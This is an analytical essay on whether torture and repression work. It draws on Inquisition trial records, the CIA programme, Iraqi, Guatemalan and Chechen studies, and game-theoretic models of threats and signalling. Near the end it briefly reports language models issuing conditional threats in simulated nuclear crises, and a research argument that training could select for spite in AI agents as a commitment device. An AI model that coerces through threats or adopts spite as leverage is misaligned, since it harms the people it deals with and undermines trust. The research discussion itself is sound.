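The Spanish Inquisition's courts hunted baptised Christians who secretly practised Judaism or Islam, among other heretics. The Inquisition was not ashamed of torture, and its clerks recorded what prisoners said while officials tortured them. The political scientist Ron Hassner used these records for an article, *The Cost of Torture* (2020), and a book, *Anatomy of Torture* (2022).

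One manuscript covers 1,046 cases that came before the tribunal in Toledo between 1575 and 1610. The inquisitors tortured 123 of the suspects, or about 12 per cent. *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a summary of Hassner's article, explains that torture came late in the process. The inquisitors first built a case from other sources, sometimes over years. They arrested the suspect without naming the charge, left him in a cell for weeks or months, then brought him before the judges and told him to tell the truth. If he said nothing, they sent him back to his cell. Even when they used torture, they usually asked no specific questions, because they knew that a prisoner in pain would agree to whatever they suggested.

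Of the 123 suspects the inquisitors tortured, 29 per cent confessed, or about 36 people. All of these confessions fitted the court's existing evidence closely enough for a conviction. Among the suspects they did not torture, 42 per cent confessed, or nearly 390 people. The inquisitors mostly tortured people who had already refused to confess, so these rates do not show that torture made people less likely to talk. The tortured group was more stubborn to begin with and may have included more innocent people. The totals are more informative than the rates, and about eleven in twelve confessions came without torture.

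One transcript from Mexico City shows what the inquisitors hoped to hear. In May 1596 they tortured Pedro Rodríguez Saz, who at first insisted that the witnesses against him had lied. They replied only that he should tell the truth. He then described a Jewish fast at Manuel de Lucena's house, named six people who had been there with him, said he could not remember whether a seventh had come, and recalled what he ate that night.

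Hassner could compare details like these with what other witnesses had said. Prisoners who spoke under torture and witnesses who had never faced it gave corresponding accounts of collaborators, places, events and practices, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020). The inquisitors were still sceptical of what they heard in the torture chamber. The historian Homza says in an article from her university, William & Mary, that they had to have the prisoner reaffirm his confession later.

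Matching accounts tend to repeat what interrogators already know, though. The chapter *Corroborative Torture* in Hassner (2022) examines a second wave of trials against suspected secret Jews in Mexico City. The inquisitors tortured people eleven times, mostly towards the end, and in each case several others had already named the victim. The inquisitors learned no new names. Hassner contrasts these sessions with earlier, exploratory ones, so the Inquisition did sometimes torture people in search of leads.

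On his publications page, *Intelligence and Interrogation*, Hassner writes that torture has sometimes forced victims to reveal crucial and truthful information they would otherwise have withheld. Even if a victim would have stayed silent, the court might have learned the same thing from a neighbour or another prisoner, as it did with the names in Mexico City.

### Whether matching testimony is true

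Two witnesses may agree because both are telling the truth or because both are saying what the inquisitors want to hear. Hassner answers that the inquisitors avoided leading questions. But a prisoner could often guess what they wanted to hear, especially if his relatives had already been imprisoned.

Salomon's 2007 essay *Spanish Marranism Re-examined* describes how this could happen. He studied the trials of the Moras, an extended family from Quintanar and Alcázar in central Spain. Two French historians, Révah and Amiel, had concluded from the trial files that the family secretly practised Judaism. Salomon thinks the files don't prove this. He points out that even Amiel accepts that prisoners had no hope of surviving unless they made all the denunciations the court expected.

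Francisco de Mora Molina made more than fifty denunciations. He named 42relatives, a family retainer, and the sons of a man called Cristóbal de Mora, who in fact had no sons. By October 1590 the inquisitors had tortured him and come close to executing him. That month he wrote to one of them from a freezing cell to ask whether his wife, whom they had also arrested, could join him. He said that she had a good mattress and that he would make her tell them about everyone she knew of.

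Some of his relatives lived in the territory of the Toledo tribunal, and in August 1590 they tried to avoid arrest by confessing first. One man denounced 35 members of the family, and 11 more people came forward the next day. The inquisitors jailed them all, and their further denunciations led to 13 new arrests. Of the 27 people convicted of practising Judaism at the public sentencing in Toledo the following June, 24 had volunteered their confessions and denounced one another. The court spared all 24 the stake, although one had already died in prison.

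These trials fall within the dates of Hassner's Toledo manuscript. They show why testimony given without torture is a doubtful standard for judging testimony given under torture. The relatives had strong reasons to agree with one another, whatever the truth was. Witnesses outside the prison could also have their own motives. Mora Molina complained that one accuser had offered to withdraw his testimony in exchange for cloth for a suit.

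Salomon wrote 13 years before Hassner's article appeared, and most of his evidence concerns one family. He shows that the prisoners needed to give the expected answers, but those answers might have been true, as Révah and Amiel believe. Hassner's book also uses trials from Ciudad Real, where the Inquisition opened a tribunal in 1483, and the doubts about those trials are greater. Salomon calls the Inquisition's early years notorious for credulity, and notes that nearly all of the earliest published trials from Ciudad Real ended in a death sentence. The historian Soyer (2017) thinks the Spanish and Portuguese files offer far more evidence that torture is counterproductive.

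A little arithmetic shows how much depends on whether an innocent prisoner could guess the expected story. When a prisoner gives a confession that matches the file, the court should update as follows:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance that a guilty prisoner gives a matching confession ÷ chance that an innocent one does)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that several people have named a suspect, the court is already 90 per cent sure of his guilt, and under torture 30 per cent of guilty prisoners but only 3 per cent of innocent ones give a confession that matches the accusations. A matching confession then raises the court's confidence to 99 per cent, and the lack of one lowers it to 87. If innocent prisoners can guess the story half as often as guilty ones can tell it, a matching confession raises the figure only to 95. If they can guess it just as often, the figure stays at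 90 whether or not the suspect confesses.

A confession could change the court's estimate of guilt much more when the court knows little about the suspect. If guilty prisoners are again ten times as likely to confess as innocent ones, a confession would raise that estimate from 50 per cent to 91. But the court would have little evidence to check the confession against, so it would have no good way of telling a true account from an invented one.

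### The American programme after 2001

American interrogators after September 2001 did the opposite of much of this. Hassner describes them as amateurs who tortured hastily, without strict procedures, and never built expertise. They chose al-Qaeda leaders for their guilt rather than for what they were likely to reveal. According to the Everything Is Horrible review, they also demanded particular information, which contaminated the answers.

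The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA's programme examined successes that the agency credited to its "enhanced interrogation techniques". According to a passage from the report quoted by the Center for Victims of Torture, which campaigns against torture, some of these successes had no connection with anything detainees said during or after the techniques. In the other cases, the CIA wrongly claimed that the techniques had produced information it couldn't have got otherwise. Intelligence agencies already had the information from other sources, or the detainee had given it before the techniques began. The committee also concluded that the CIA had misled policymakers and the public about how well the programme worked.

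Several former senior CIA officials rejected that conclusion. On a website called CIA Saved Lives, they maintained that the programme had disrupted plots and helped find al-Qaeda leaders, according to USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The Coming Arab Backlash*. Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, also said in 2009 that interrogators had learned valuable things in sessions that included the techniques. His statement is compatible with the committee's findings, because detainees could have given that information before anyone hurt them. From the American evidence, Hassner thinks that torture sometimes yielded useful intelligence, but that it was often modest and often misleading.

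The Senate committee and Hassner partly describe the same thing in different terms. In Mexico City, the inquisitors wanted torture to confirm what other witnesses had said. The CIA had promised more, so when its detainees merely confirmed what the agencies already knew, the committee counted that against the programme. Confirmation has some value, as the 90 to 99 per cent example shows, but much less than discovering a plot.

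*Torturing America*, an article in the Cornell International Affairs Review, reports that the lead to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a senior al-Qaeda leader, came from an informant whom the CIA paid $25 million. The Bush administration had credited his capture to information from a detainee named Abu Zubaydah, but according to the article, the CIA already knew what Zubaydah told it. The review is a student journal, so the details deserve some caution. Comparing the two sources is still right, because the value of the capture is no argument for torture if an informant will sell the same lead.

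Torturing Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who trained fighters for al-Qaeda, produced misleading information, which was worse than learning nothing. He said that Iraq had supplied al-Qaeda with chemical and biological weapons, and President Bush relied on his account when he made the case for invading Iraq in a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002. Al-Libi recanted when interrogators showed him contradictory evidence, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The 9/11 Commission and the Senate Intelligence Committee both later concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda had no collaborative relationship, although they may have had contacts.

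A simple comparison of success and failure leaves out this third outcome, in which someone believes a false answer and acts on it. With p_f as the chance of that and L as the loss it causes, torture is worth

p_s·V − p_f·L − c_s

The garrison that tortured a prisoner to find an arms store had an expected gain of 5. If there is also a one-in-five chance that he sends its soldiers into a trap and it loses 50 (L), the expected gain becomes an expected loss of 5. In the al-Libi case, L included part of the losses from a war.

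Checking would have helped only if the decision-makers had wanted to know the answer. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both questioned al-Libi's credibility in reports, but administration officials kept repeating his claim. A government seeking support for a policy can use a false answer as well as a true one. In that case, inflicting suffering may still serve a purpose, but the information motive does not explain it.

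### What victims in Iraq reported

Interrogators have reasons to exaggerate their successes, so the people they tortured are an important second source. *How Torture Fails* (Einolf, 2022) examined the testimony of 57 people whom Saddam Hussein's regime had tortured in Iraq. Most said that they had resisted and given up nothing. Some who were innocent falsely confessed to satisfy their torturers. Some who had worked against the regime gave accurate information at first, then inaccurate information when the torture continued.

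The prisoners' reasons closely match the theory. They knew that the regime relied on confessions to convict people, and they expected that giving information would only bring more torture. Baliga and Ely had derived the second reason from a model of a calculating suspect. The prisoners' accounts are also evidence that some torture victims can weigh consequences, though these accounts come only from survivors.

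Survivors are not a fair sample, however. Someone whose confession led to his execution cannot be interviewed, and people may prefer to remember that they held out. Even so, in another count from Saddam's Iraq, 12 of 31 former detainees who said they had acted against the regime also said they had given accurate information about those actions under torture. That is 39 per cent, which is too high to claim that torture never produces the truth. But an interrogator who hears both true and false answers still has to tell them apart.

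### Time, bureaucracy and something to check against

The Inquisition could tell them apart better than most torturers because it had no deadline and could leave a prisoner in a cell for a year while it questioned his neighbours. Hassner says that no case in history even remotely resembles the ticking bomb, and he thinks torture is too slow to deal with one anyway.

The Inquisition also had a bureaucracy that could wait, keep records and learn from them. This may have eased the commitment problem, since a prisoner could not expect such a court to lose interest after a few hours, but it did not remove the problem. About 70 per cent of the people tortured in Toledo never confessed, and when the other evidence was weak, the court released many prisoners who stayed silent. Hassner concludes that a modern state would need a similar apparatus to get similar results, and would have to torture thousands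 of people, regardless of their guilt, for modest intelligence that would at best confirm other sources.

Above all, the inquisitors had independent evidence. They gathered denunciations, interviewed acquaintances and planted informers in the cells, then checked the prisoner's account against what they had learned. These methods also uncover information directly, so the better an institution is at them, the higher its p_a (the chance of succeeding without torture) and the less torture can add. Even the Gestapo, which had few scruples about torture, relied heavily on informers and on people who voluntarily denounced their neighbours.

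The people in the Toledo figures who confessed without torture knew that the Inquisition tortured and burned people, and that threat may have contributed to some of their confessions. The share of confessions that came without torture therefore does not show what a court that never tortured anyone could have achieved through patient questioning alone.

Some answers are easy to check even though the questioner did not know them beforehand. In *Evidence Gained from Torture*, Franklin treats being checkable in this way as the condition for reliable information. Older writers on the law gave the example of a murderer who says he buried the weapon under a certain tree. The judge can send someone to dig, which will either turn up new evidence or soon show that the answer was false.

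A witness told a Senate committee that about two-thirds of the Filipinos whom American forces tortured during the 1899 to 1902 war in the Philippines had cooperated and revealed where weapons were hidden. Soldiers could check these answers by looking, so the information motive is more plausible here than in most cases that governments cite. But the figure is one witness's estimate, and it does not show how many weapons the army could have found with searches, rewards or paid informers.

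## Testing for a deterrence motive: when does fear produce compliance?

When the motive for torture is deterrence, the victim need not know or have done anything, because the torturer hopes to change the behaviour of people who are mostly elsewhere. An army in the Philippines could torture a villager to make his neighbours stop feeding the rebels, even if he had no idea where the rebels hid their rifles. Blakeley thinks most state torture is meant to deter, and describes its function as stability.

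A regime that inflicts suffering to frighten people does not have the interrogator's problem of telling true answers from false ones. But it does need people to hear about the suffering, and the result depends on how they respond. They may comply. They may also decide that complying will not protect them, or become angry enough to join the opposition.

### A torturer who would rather not

In *The "game" of torture*, Wantchekon and Healy describe a game with three players. A state decides whether to endorse torture, a torturer acts for the state, and a victim decides whether to hold out. Some torturers are sadists and others are "sensitive", and victims differ in how much they can bear. Neither the torturer nor the victim knows the other's type.

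Suppose the state wants information. A sensitive torturer would like to stop as soon as he is sure that the prisoner will not talk, but he can't tell strong prisoners from weak ones without testing them, so he may use some force to find out. A weak prisoner has a reason to hold out for a while, since a sensitive torturer might soon give up. Because this mutual testing involves torture, some torture will happen once a state endorses it for information, even if the state employs no sadists.

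Wantchekon and Healy conclude that if the state wants to intimidate its opponents, every type of torturer will behave sadistically, and torture will become both more common and more cruel. The sensitive torturer no longer has a reason to stop, because nothing the prisoner says can achieve the state's goal, and gentler treatment produces less of the fear the state wants. We can therefore infer little about a torturer's own tastes from his cruelty, since a sadist and a reluctant official would behave alike.

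Their remedy is a "culture" of individual resistance, which they consider the only effective one. If torturers expect nearly every prisoner to hold out, they gain little by testing anyone, and the state gains little by endorsing torture. One brave prisoner is not enough to create that expectation. Policies of refusing all threats rest on the same idea. But each prisoner who resists suffers the pain, while most of the benefit goes to people whom the state might otherwise have arrested later. When the purpose of torture is intimidation, onlookers have to resist too, because even a prisoner who never talks serves as a warning if his neighbours stay at home.

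### What a threat is worth

Suppose an agent demands something worth D to it and threatens to hurt the target for refusing. The target complies with probability P. Carrying out the threat costs the agent e. If the agent is committed, meaning that it will certainly do what it threatened, the threat is worth

P·D − (1 − P)·e

The threat's expected value is positive only if P is greater than e/(D + e). With D = 10 and e = 2, the threshold is one sixth. If three targets in ten comply, the threat is worth 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. If only one in ten complies, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent would do better not to threaten. In this example, a culture of resistance would have to persuade people to refuse more than five times in six to make the threat a net loss.

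The formula overstates the value of threats because it counts people who would have complied anyway. If two in ten would comply without a threat, the agent would gain 2 without making one, so a threat that raises compliance to three in ten leaves the agent 0.4 worse off.

An agent that cares only about results and has not bound itself to carry out its threat will let the matter drop once the target refuses. It has already lost the 10, and hurting the target would lose it another 2 without recovering the 10. A target who understands this will ignore the threat. A threatener's protection comes from other people's belief that it will act. Schelling illustrates this in *The Art of Commitment* with a character in a novel who has the means to kill but is safe only because others believe he would use them. Schelling adds that this belief benefits the character whether he is a fanatic or a fake.

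An agent can have a reason to punish a refusal if it expects to make more threats later. Suppose it will face a similar target every month, and all of them will stop believing its threats if it lets one refusal go unpunished. Punishing lowers the agent's payoff by 2 now but preserves a series of future threats worth 1.6 each. If the agent values next month's gains at a fraction δ of this month's, the series is worth 1.6δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 2 when δ is above about 0.56. An agent this patient will therefore punish the person who refused, even though it's too late to change that person's decision, so that later targets believe its threats.

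An agent can't make its threats credible by punishing refusals if everyone knows which threat will be the last. It would have no reason to carry out that threat, because there would be nobody left to deter. Punishing the previous refusal would therefore not make the last threat more credible, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier threat. Punishment can build credibility only if nobody knows when the threats will end, or if targets suspect that the agent likes punishing people.

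An effective threat has to be carried out against only a small share of the people it targets. Schelling gives the example of prisons, which succeed at keeping criminals off the streets by holding many of them, but succeed at deterring crime when few people have to be locked up. A regime that has to torture a large share of the people it threatens, year after year, is either failing to deter them or torturing for another reason. The share matters more than the number, because even a threat that 99 per cent of people obey leaves ten thousand to punish in a population of a million.

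### Guatemala, month by month

According to the political scientist Sullivan, about 80 per cent of states faced allegations of torture in an average year between 1981 and 2010, including nearly all fighting insurgencies. Governments evidently expect torture to help. Sullivan (2014) was the first to test that expectation with local statistics, in *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency*.

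He chose the civil war in Guatemala, where skilled military personnel tortured people with little fear of punishment. From 22 press and NGO sources and thousands of interviews, he assembled monthly records of violence in each municipality from 1977 to 1994. He then matched places where torture had occurred with similar places where it had not, and compared how the number of killings changed in each. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between places and of nationwide trends, but not the effects of other local events that coincided with the torture.

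After torture, killings by insurgents showed no robust change, but killings by government forces rose significantly, in some cases in surrounding areas too. Sullivan suggests that the insurgents reorganised, or used the torture to rally support, while the army varied its methods much less.

Torture may have caused the increase in government killings by weakening soldiers' restraint or giving them more names to pursue. Alternatively, the army may have decided to torture and kill in the same places for the same reason. Kubota (2018), in *Explaining State Violence in the Guatemalan Civil War*, found that rebel attacks made state violence more likely, especially when they injured people and were aimed at the security forces. Such attacks could have prompted both the torture and the killings.

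The result for insurgents is firmer but narrow. Sullivan measured killings over short periods by people who had already taken up arms. A teacher who stops going to union meetings because a colleague was tortured would not change his figures. The study is good evidence against the idea that torture stops insurgents from killing people, but it does not test Blakeley's claim that torture keeps the rest of the population passive.

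### Whether repression reduces dissent

Research on wider populations rarely isolates torture from other forms of repression, such as arrests, beatings, shelling and killings, but it can still show whether people who fear the state obey it.

Backlash raises e in the threat calculation. If each punishment also turned a neighbour into an opponent who did another 10 in damage to the regime, e would rise from 2 to 12, and the threshold for P would rise from one in six to more than one in two.

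One would expect backlash to be worse when the violence is indiscriminate, meaning that the state targets people for where they live rather than for what they did. People who expect to be shelled whether or not they obey gain nothing by obeying. Siroky and Dzutsati report that scholars and strategists generally agree that selective violence works better.

Russia's war in Chechnya offers a test because Russian artillery sometimes fired at random intervals on random days, with no evidence of enemy movement. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared villages that the Russians shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that they did not. Insurgent attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. Most earlier theories and studies had concluded that indiscriminate violence backfires because it creates new grievances and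 drives its victims to the rebels.

*Random or Retributive?* (2016), a reply published in World Politics, accepts that attacks decreased in the targeted places in the short term but disputes what follows from this. It argues that researchers had neglected timing and location, and had treated retaliation as if it were random fire. A local lull is weak evidence of deterrence in any case, since fighters can wait a few months or attack from the next valley.

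*Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov, 2022) tries to reconcile the two sides. In its model, civilians in a civil war want above all to survive, so they support whichever side is safer to support. Suppose three in four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must then fire three times as much to keep up, and many of its misses hit bystanders. At low and moderate levels of government violence, the rebels can answer each escalation with their own. Beyond some threshold, they lose people faster than they can recruit them, and the rebellion collapses even if the government has killed more innocent people than the rebels.

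Zhukov tested this on monthly data from 14 Chechen districts between 2000 and 2012. His main model predicts less than one rebel attack in an average district after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and less than one again after a month with 250. Data from 71 countries showed a similar rise and fall in 60 to 94 per cent of places, depending on the dataset, but these comparisons had weaker controls.

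Little data supports the upper end of that curve. The average district had 17 government operations a month, and Zhukov notes that extreme escalation is rare. A second version of his model, which allows for a sudden break, puts the threshold at 187 operations and predicts 297 rebel attacks a month just below it, although no district in the data had more than 64 attacks in a month.

Even when attacks really fall, fear may be only a small part of the reason. Hundreds of operations in a month kill and capture many rebels, who then stop attacking whether or not anyone else is frightened, which is what Schelling calls brute force. Zhukov's threshold combines the loss of fighters with the loss of willing recruits, so we cannot tell from it how much of the effect is deterrence.

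His results on information are more relevant to capable agents. Governments with many secret police agencies reached the threshold at 5.7 standard deviations above their average monthly violence, against 11.5 for the others, though this is only a correlation. "Violence is a substitute for information," he writes. A government that knows who its opponents are can frighten them by hurting fewer people, or simply arrest them, but this requires keeping the population under constant surveillance.

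### Fear, anger and obedience

*Political repression motivates anti-government violence* (Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and Petersen, 2023) analysed 101 nationally representative samples with 139,266 respondents on three continents. People who perceived more repression were more likely to say they intended to use violence against the government. But people who already hate a government may notice more of its abuses, and stating an intention in a survey is much easier than acting on it.

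An experiment can avoid the first difficulty. For *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lauren Young recruited 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. She randomly assigned some to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and the others to a neutral one. The frightened group became more pessimistic, less willing to take risks and less willing to dissent. The Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of her talk, *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* (2016), reports that actual dissenting behaviour fell by 14 to 23 per cent.

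Real repression provokes other emotions as well. Around Zimbabwe's 2018 election, opposition supporters and people with no party became more willing to protest if they saw or heard about political intimidation in their own community, although the effect was gone a few weeks later. Young's experiment isolates fear, which does seem to keep people from protesting, but a regime cannot choose to produce fear without anger.

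Who controls the violence also affects where it happens. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Elite Cohesion and the Politics of Electoral Repression* reports on Young's later study of more than 5,000 incidents of electoral violence in Zimbabwe between 2000 and 2023. When the ruling elite was united, as in 2002, the security forces concentrated on competitive districts, where frightening voters could change the result. Militias attacked people in the ruling party's own strongholds when the elite was divided, as in 2000 and 2008, even though there was less to gain there and a greater risk of backlash.

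The effect of repression also depends on the opposition's motives. In *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr use a model to show that repression has less effect on people who rebel for material rewards. It reduces their numbers and makes victory less likely, but each remaining rebel can expect a larger share of the spoils.

Fear may also produce only some of the behaviour that a regime needs. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, reconstructed the Second World War careers of almost 12 million Red Army soldiers and linked them to pre-war secret police files. Soldiers from places that Stalin had repressed more heavily were less likely to desert, surrender or go missing, and more likely to die fighting. But they won fewer medals for bravery.

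Rozenas and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Repression alienates soldiers, so they want to do less for the state, but it also makes them expect punishment if they do less than their orders require. Let ω be the effort a soldier would make without repression, ā the effort his orders demand, r the amount of repression, α the strength of alienation and δ the strength of deterrence. A soldier reluctant enough to fall short of his orders under repression chooses

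a = (ω + r(δā − α))/(1 + δr)

while a keener soldier, who has no punishment to fear, chooses ω − αr. Suppose, with invented numbers, that orders demand an effort of 10 and that r, α and δ are all 1. A soldier who would have made an effort of 4 now makes one of 6.5. A soldier who would have made an effort of 12 drops to 11. The reluctant one is more obedient and the keen one shows less initiative.

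Discrimination could have produced part of the pattern, if commanders gave these men worse postings or withheld their medals. Rozenas and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found the same differences among soldiers serving in the same units at the same time. If their explanation is right, an agent has more reason to use fear when it wants people to stay at home or follow simple orders than when it needs their judgement.

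### Why hurt people instead of killing, jailing or paying them?

Even where fear works, the agent may have a better way to get the same result.

Killing stops an opponent permanently, whatever he believes, and can also deter other people by frightening them. But a dead person cannot obey, and Schelling observes that live captives have often been worth more than dead enemies because other people will make concessions to protect them. Suffering is therefore more useful to an agent that wants continuing cooperation than to one that wants to remove someone. Governments facing terrorism seem to prefer removal. *Who Tortures the Terrorists?* (Conrad et al., 2014) cites research by Piazza and Walsh in which transnational terrorism led governments to kill and "disappear" more people, but not to torture more.

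Prison restrains even people who are not afraid, but the state has to know whom to lock up and pay for cells and guards. Fear can deter opponents the police have never identified, so it is more useful to a poorly informed regime.

A bribe uses up some of the agent's resources when it works, whereas a threat does so when it fails. Suppose D is still 10, e is still 2, and a bribe of 3 would persuade the same share of people as the threat does.

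| Share who comply | Value of the threat | Value of the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 6.3 |

The threat is better only when more than 40 per cent of people comply. This helps explain why rulers threaten whole populations and bribe small groups. A ruler who pays a million people to stay at home also pays those who had no plans to go out. Threatening them costs little if nearly everyone obeys.

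Outside scrutiny can make a government less willing to use violence. Sullivan (2016), in *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations*, quotes an interview with a former Guatemalan army officer about how to deal with squatters. The army had previously "cleansed" them, but the officer now favoured paying them off, because "we are more conscious of the international coverage now. For the loans." He was not sure it would work. The tortured bodies of twelve abducted leaders of the squatters' movement later turned up in the city dump.

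Foreign scrutiny had made open violence riskier for the government, but it had not stopped the violence. Sullivan cites the case as an example of authorities moving or hiding repression so that monitors would find less of it. Such secrecy protects the loans, but it conflicts with deterrence, which requires the squatters to hear what happened. Bodies in a public dump could warn the squatters while still letting the government deny responsibility to foreign monitors.

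A ruler who relies on fear needs people who can carry out his threats. Young points out in *The Psychology of Repression and Dissent in Autocracy* that the forces an autocrat builds to coerce citizens can also overthrow him or demand a larger share of his resources. He bears that risk even when his threats succeed and nobody has to carry them out.

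## Testing for a signalling motive: when does cruelty show strength or resolve?

A weak ruler can say that he will stop at nothing to keep power as easily as a strong one can, so opponents have no reason to believe the claim. They learn more from a costly signal, an action that reveals something about the sender because a different kind of sender would not find it worth taking.

Suppose an opposition cannot tell whether its government is strong or weak, and being taken for strong is worth B to either kind. A signal that costs a strong government c_S and a weak one c_W separates them only if

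c_S < B < c_W

If both costs are below B, every government sends the signal and nobody learns anything from it. If both are above B, no government sends it. For example, a leader might accept a risk of prosecution if he is ever overthrown, which would be a loss of 40 to him. If a strong leader has a 10 per cent chance of falling and a weak one 50 per cent, the expected costs are 4 and 20. With B at 10, only the strong leader will accept the risk. (These numbers are invented.)

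Deterrence changes what people expect to suffer if they disobey, while signalling changes what they believe about the agent. A junta that tortures the fallen president's bodyguards shows what kind of people have taken over, even though there is no longer a president to deter anyone from guarding. The signal can also deter if onlookers conclude that the junta is ruthless and expect worse treatment themselves. A gang recruit who beats up a stranger to impress the gang is signalling without deterring, because his audience is on his own side.

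### Why torturers sign a treaty against torture

Among autocracies, those that torture more have been more likely to sign the UN Convention against Torture. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2010) explains signing as a signal of resolve. The treaty requires its members to try or extradite suspected torturers on their territory, so a leader who signs, tortures and then loses power has fewer safe places to go. This risk matters less to a leader who is confident of staying in power. By signing and then openly continuing to torture, he shows his opponents that he will do whatever it takes to keep power. They then try less hard to remove him, which allows him to torture less. A leader who does not sign looks vulnerable and faces more opposition.

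Idriss Déby's government in Chad fits this account. It signed the UN Convention against Torture in June 1995 while facing armed opposition. The next year torture fell from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale, and in 1997 several armed groups negotiated an end to their insurgency.

In the basic model, a government chooses an amount of torture t while the opposition chooses an amount of effort e, and the government survives with probability t/(t + e). Holding power is worth R. Each unit of torture costs the government θ, which is low for strong governments and which the opposition cannot observe. Signing multiplies that cost by k, so the government gets

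R·t/(t + e) − kθt

where k is 1 if it does not sign. Hollyer and Rosendorff find that every government signs if k is below 1.5, and that above this level only governments with a low θ do.

This version barely meets the condition for a costly signal. When the government chooses the best t, its payoff is (√R − √(kθe))². Signing raises k and lowers e, so it increases the payoff only if the product ke falls, which doesn't depend on θ. In equilibrium, strong and weak governments are all indifferent about signing, so the strong ones have no particular reason to sign. A second version, in which the leader faces punishment only after losing power, avoids this problem because a strong leader is less likely to lose power.

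Hollyer and Rosendorff tested their predictions on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. Regimes that signed at some point lost power at about half the rate of similar regimes that never did. However, leaders who stay in power longer have more chances to sign, which would produce some of this difference even if signing meant nothing. A year-by-year analysis that avoids this bias also found that regimes were less likely to fall in the year after signing, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Neither result shows that signing kept leaders in power, because the model predicts that the more secure leaders will sign.

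The evidence on opposition and torture is weaker. Deaths in civil wars fell after governments signed, but very few of these countries were at war at the time, and the deaths reflect the government's violence as well as the rebels'. Of 28 estimates covering strikes, riots and other unrest, 23 pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant. Torture fell by about half a point on the five-point scale, again with borderline significance. A cruder three-point index showed no clear change.

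It is also doubtful whether anyone at the time thought signing was risky. The best illustration of the risk is the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. In proceedings that began in 1998, Britain's Law Lords ruled that he could face extradition for offences committed after Britain ratified the Convention in 1988. The regimes in the data had decided whether to sign by 1996, before the case began.

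Other scholars explain the pattern without signalling. Hathaway argued that autocracies have no independent courts or opposition parties to enforce the treaty, so signing has almost no downside for them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe signing as done for appearances. If that were so, one would expect nearly every autocracy to sign, but 74 of the 129 regimes never did. Simmons thinks that countries generally sign because they mean to comply, and treats the torturers among them as exceptions.

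Vreeland's explanation is harder to dismiss. Dictators who allow opposition parties have more critics to torture, and those parties also press them to join human rights treaties. When he controlled for the presence of parties, the link between torture and signing was no longer statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that the link stayed about the same size, and that parties and torture are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Their reply defends their explanation without ruling out his.

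A government might also sign the treaty to commit itself to less torture in return for less opposition. Hollyer and Rosendorff object that the treaty doesn't bind the opposition to its side of the bargain. They add that weak regimes, which find torture burdensome, would gain most from such a deal, yet the regimes that torture most are the ones that sign.

### Whether cruelty makes a better signal

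A signal is credible because of what the sender loses or risks by sending it, and the victim's pain is not a loss to the sender. A government that wants to look strong can therefore take on losses or risks of its own without hurting anyone. Hollyer and Rosendorff mention North Korea's 2009 nuclear test, which many observers read as a show of strength to the country's own population, since a weak regime could not have withstood the international pressure that followed.

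Cruelty has an advantage when the audience knows that the agent can hurt people but doubts that it is willing to. A military parade shows that a ruler has tanks, but not that he would use them on his own citizens. Verbal threats do not remove that doubt either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and Claude made 34, but only 27 and 29 per cent of them, respectively, led the other side to de-escalate. The models judged a threat's credibility by whether the opponent had shown that it would act.

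Torture is still a poor way to show resolve. Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that weak regimes would copy it, because they too want to look tough in their early years, so the opposition would learn nothing from it. Their argument is not quite conclusive. If torture has greater drawbacks for weak regimes, as their model assumes, a strong regime could torture more than a weak one would be willing to. But it would have to keep increasing the suffering until weak regimes stopped copying it, when a display with fewer drawbacks for the regime might have shown its resolve just as well.

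Onlookers may also mistake torture for a sign of panic, or of a police force out of control. If they decide that the ruler simply enjoys it, they won't trust him to stop when they obey.

### How a signal can harden into a preference

An agent that really wants revenge will take it even at a large loss to itself, while one that is only pretending may hold back and reveal the pretence. In the earlier threat calculation, punishing a refusal lowered the agent's payoff by 2. An agent that valued revenge at 3 would therefore punish every refusal, even after its last threat, and targets who knew this would take its threats seriously.

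*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, gives this as one reason training might produce spite. If other agents gave way to a spiteful agent because they expected it to accept large losses in a conflict, training could select for spite as a commitment device. The paper counts a wish to frustrate others as spite even if the wish arises only under some conditions, as vengefulness does.

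Suppose two agents want the same resource and each can fight or yield. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both fight, neither gets anything. Two ordinary agents that cannot coordinate will each fight half the time, for an average of 1.5. Now suppose one agent is spiteful, and its satisfaction is its own winnings minus half of its opponent's. It prefers to fight whether its opponent fights or yields. An ordinary opponent that knows this will yield, since 1 is better than nothing.

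| Who meets whom | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Spiteful and ordinary, spite visible | 3 | 1 |
| Spiteful and ordinary, spite hidden | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 0 | 0 |

A training process that keeps the highest-scoring agents would favour visible spite while it is rare. As spite spreads, spiteful agents meet each other more often, and with random pairing their advantage disappears once they make up 60 per cent of the population. At that point, every agent's average score is only 1.2.

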